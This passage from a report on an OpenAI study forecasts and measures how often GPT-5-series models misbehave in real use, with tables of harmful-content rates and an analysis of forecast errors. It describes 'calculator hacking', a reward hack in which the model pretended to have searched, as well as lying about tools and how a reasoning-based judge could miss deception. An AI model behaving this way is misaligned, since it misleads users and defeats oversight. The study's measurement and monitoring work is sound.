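| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
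| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast p against K flagged answers out of N by

−(K·ln p + (N − K)·ln(1 − p)) / N

where lower is better. The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Common misbehaviour dominates this average. The forecast for fabricated facts did so much damage that without that one category the simulation would have come out ahead. Its success on lying about tools, where the rate tripled almost exactly as predicted, helped by nearly as much.

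Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the baseline in 8. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but they can't tell before release which categories will have them. When the simulation predicts a large change, it may be a false alarm, because the simulation occasionally makes very large errors.

### The miss on calculator hacking

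The simulation's largest error concerned a habit that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this "calculator hacking" as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a fall when the rate rose.

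To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The conversations and the model now matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The total error is the product of two factors:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations / actual rate)

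The first factor measures the effect of using conversations from the older model, and the second measures the effect of an unrealistic environment. The first factor did not exceed about 2.5 in either direction in any category, so the environment must have caused at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspected this was mainly because their software for generating answers differed from the live service's. They have since corrected the difference.

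Tools are harder to simulate in general. The result of a web search or file edit depends on things outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. The researchers had another model invent the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the simulator received the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This result is promising for coding, but it does not show that the corrected method would have predicted calculator hacking.

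### Rates across four releases

The study also shows whether harm in ordinary use fell as OpenAI released successive models. These are the measured rates per 100,000 answers for the nine categories of harmful content:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
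| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Three of the nine rates fell between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and six rose. Only non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm fell at every step. Any repairs OpenAI made between releases did not drive these rates steadily towards zero. The company's models became much harder to attack with planted instructions over an overlapping series of releases, so progress on one kind of failure evidently does not always bring progress on others.

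Like the attack rates across OpenAI's models, these rates do not come from a controlled comparison, and users' requests may also have changed. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under the same model than from one release to the next. Changes to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain some of that variation. Replaying the same openings through two models removes the effect of changing requests, but the developer would need to compare two versions that differ only in a particular repair to find out whether that repair worked.

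The rates also count only what the judge flags. Because the same judge is used for both the forecast and the later measurement, the two can agree even when both are wrong. For example, if it misses half of all harassment each time, both figures will be half the true rate. The judge relies partly on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonest behaviour, so it could miss deception if future models' reasoning shows less of their intentions.

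OpenAI's study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, programs that use the models directly, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Harm may be more or less common in this excluded traffic. The customer with 100,000 violations on Anthropic's service was using the kind of direct access that the study left out.

Outsiders can't sample private conversations. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they identified the better of two models 64% of the time using the public data. An independent auditor could use this method to spot a large problem, but not to confirm a rate near zero.

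### Misbehaviour too rare to appear

The floor of about one in 200,000 messages applies only to misbehaviour that the developer already knows how to recognise, and the floor for unfamiliar misbehaviour is higher. The researchers assumed that their search of GPT-5.4's real conversations would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times. In a sample of 700,000, a behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 would occur about 20 times on average, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is only 0.5%. If there were up to ten new kinds at least this common, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. The search found none, so any new misbehaviour was probably rarer than one in 35,000, if the search works as well as they assumed. The evidence that it does is thin. A search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but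 that is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the search only after they knew about it.

Williams and colleagues gave the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss. Importance sampling could extend the simulation to rarer failures, but not to those that arise only when people use a new tool, because no conversation with the older model contains the requests that trigger them.
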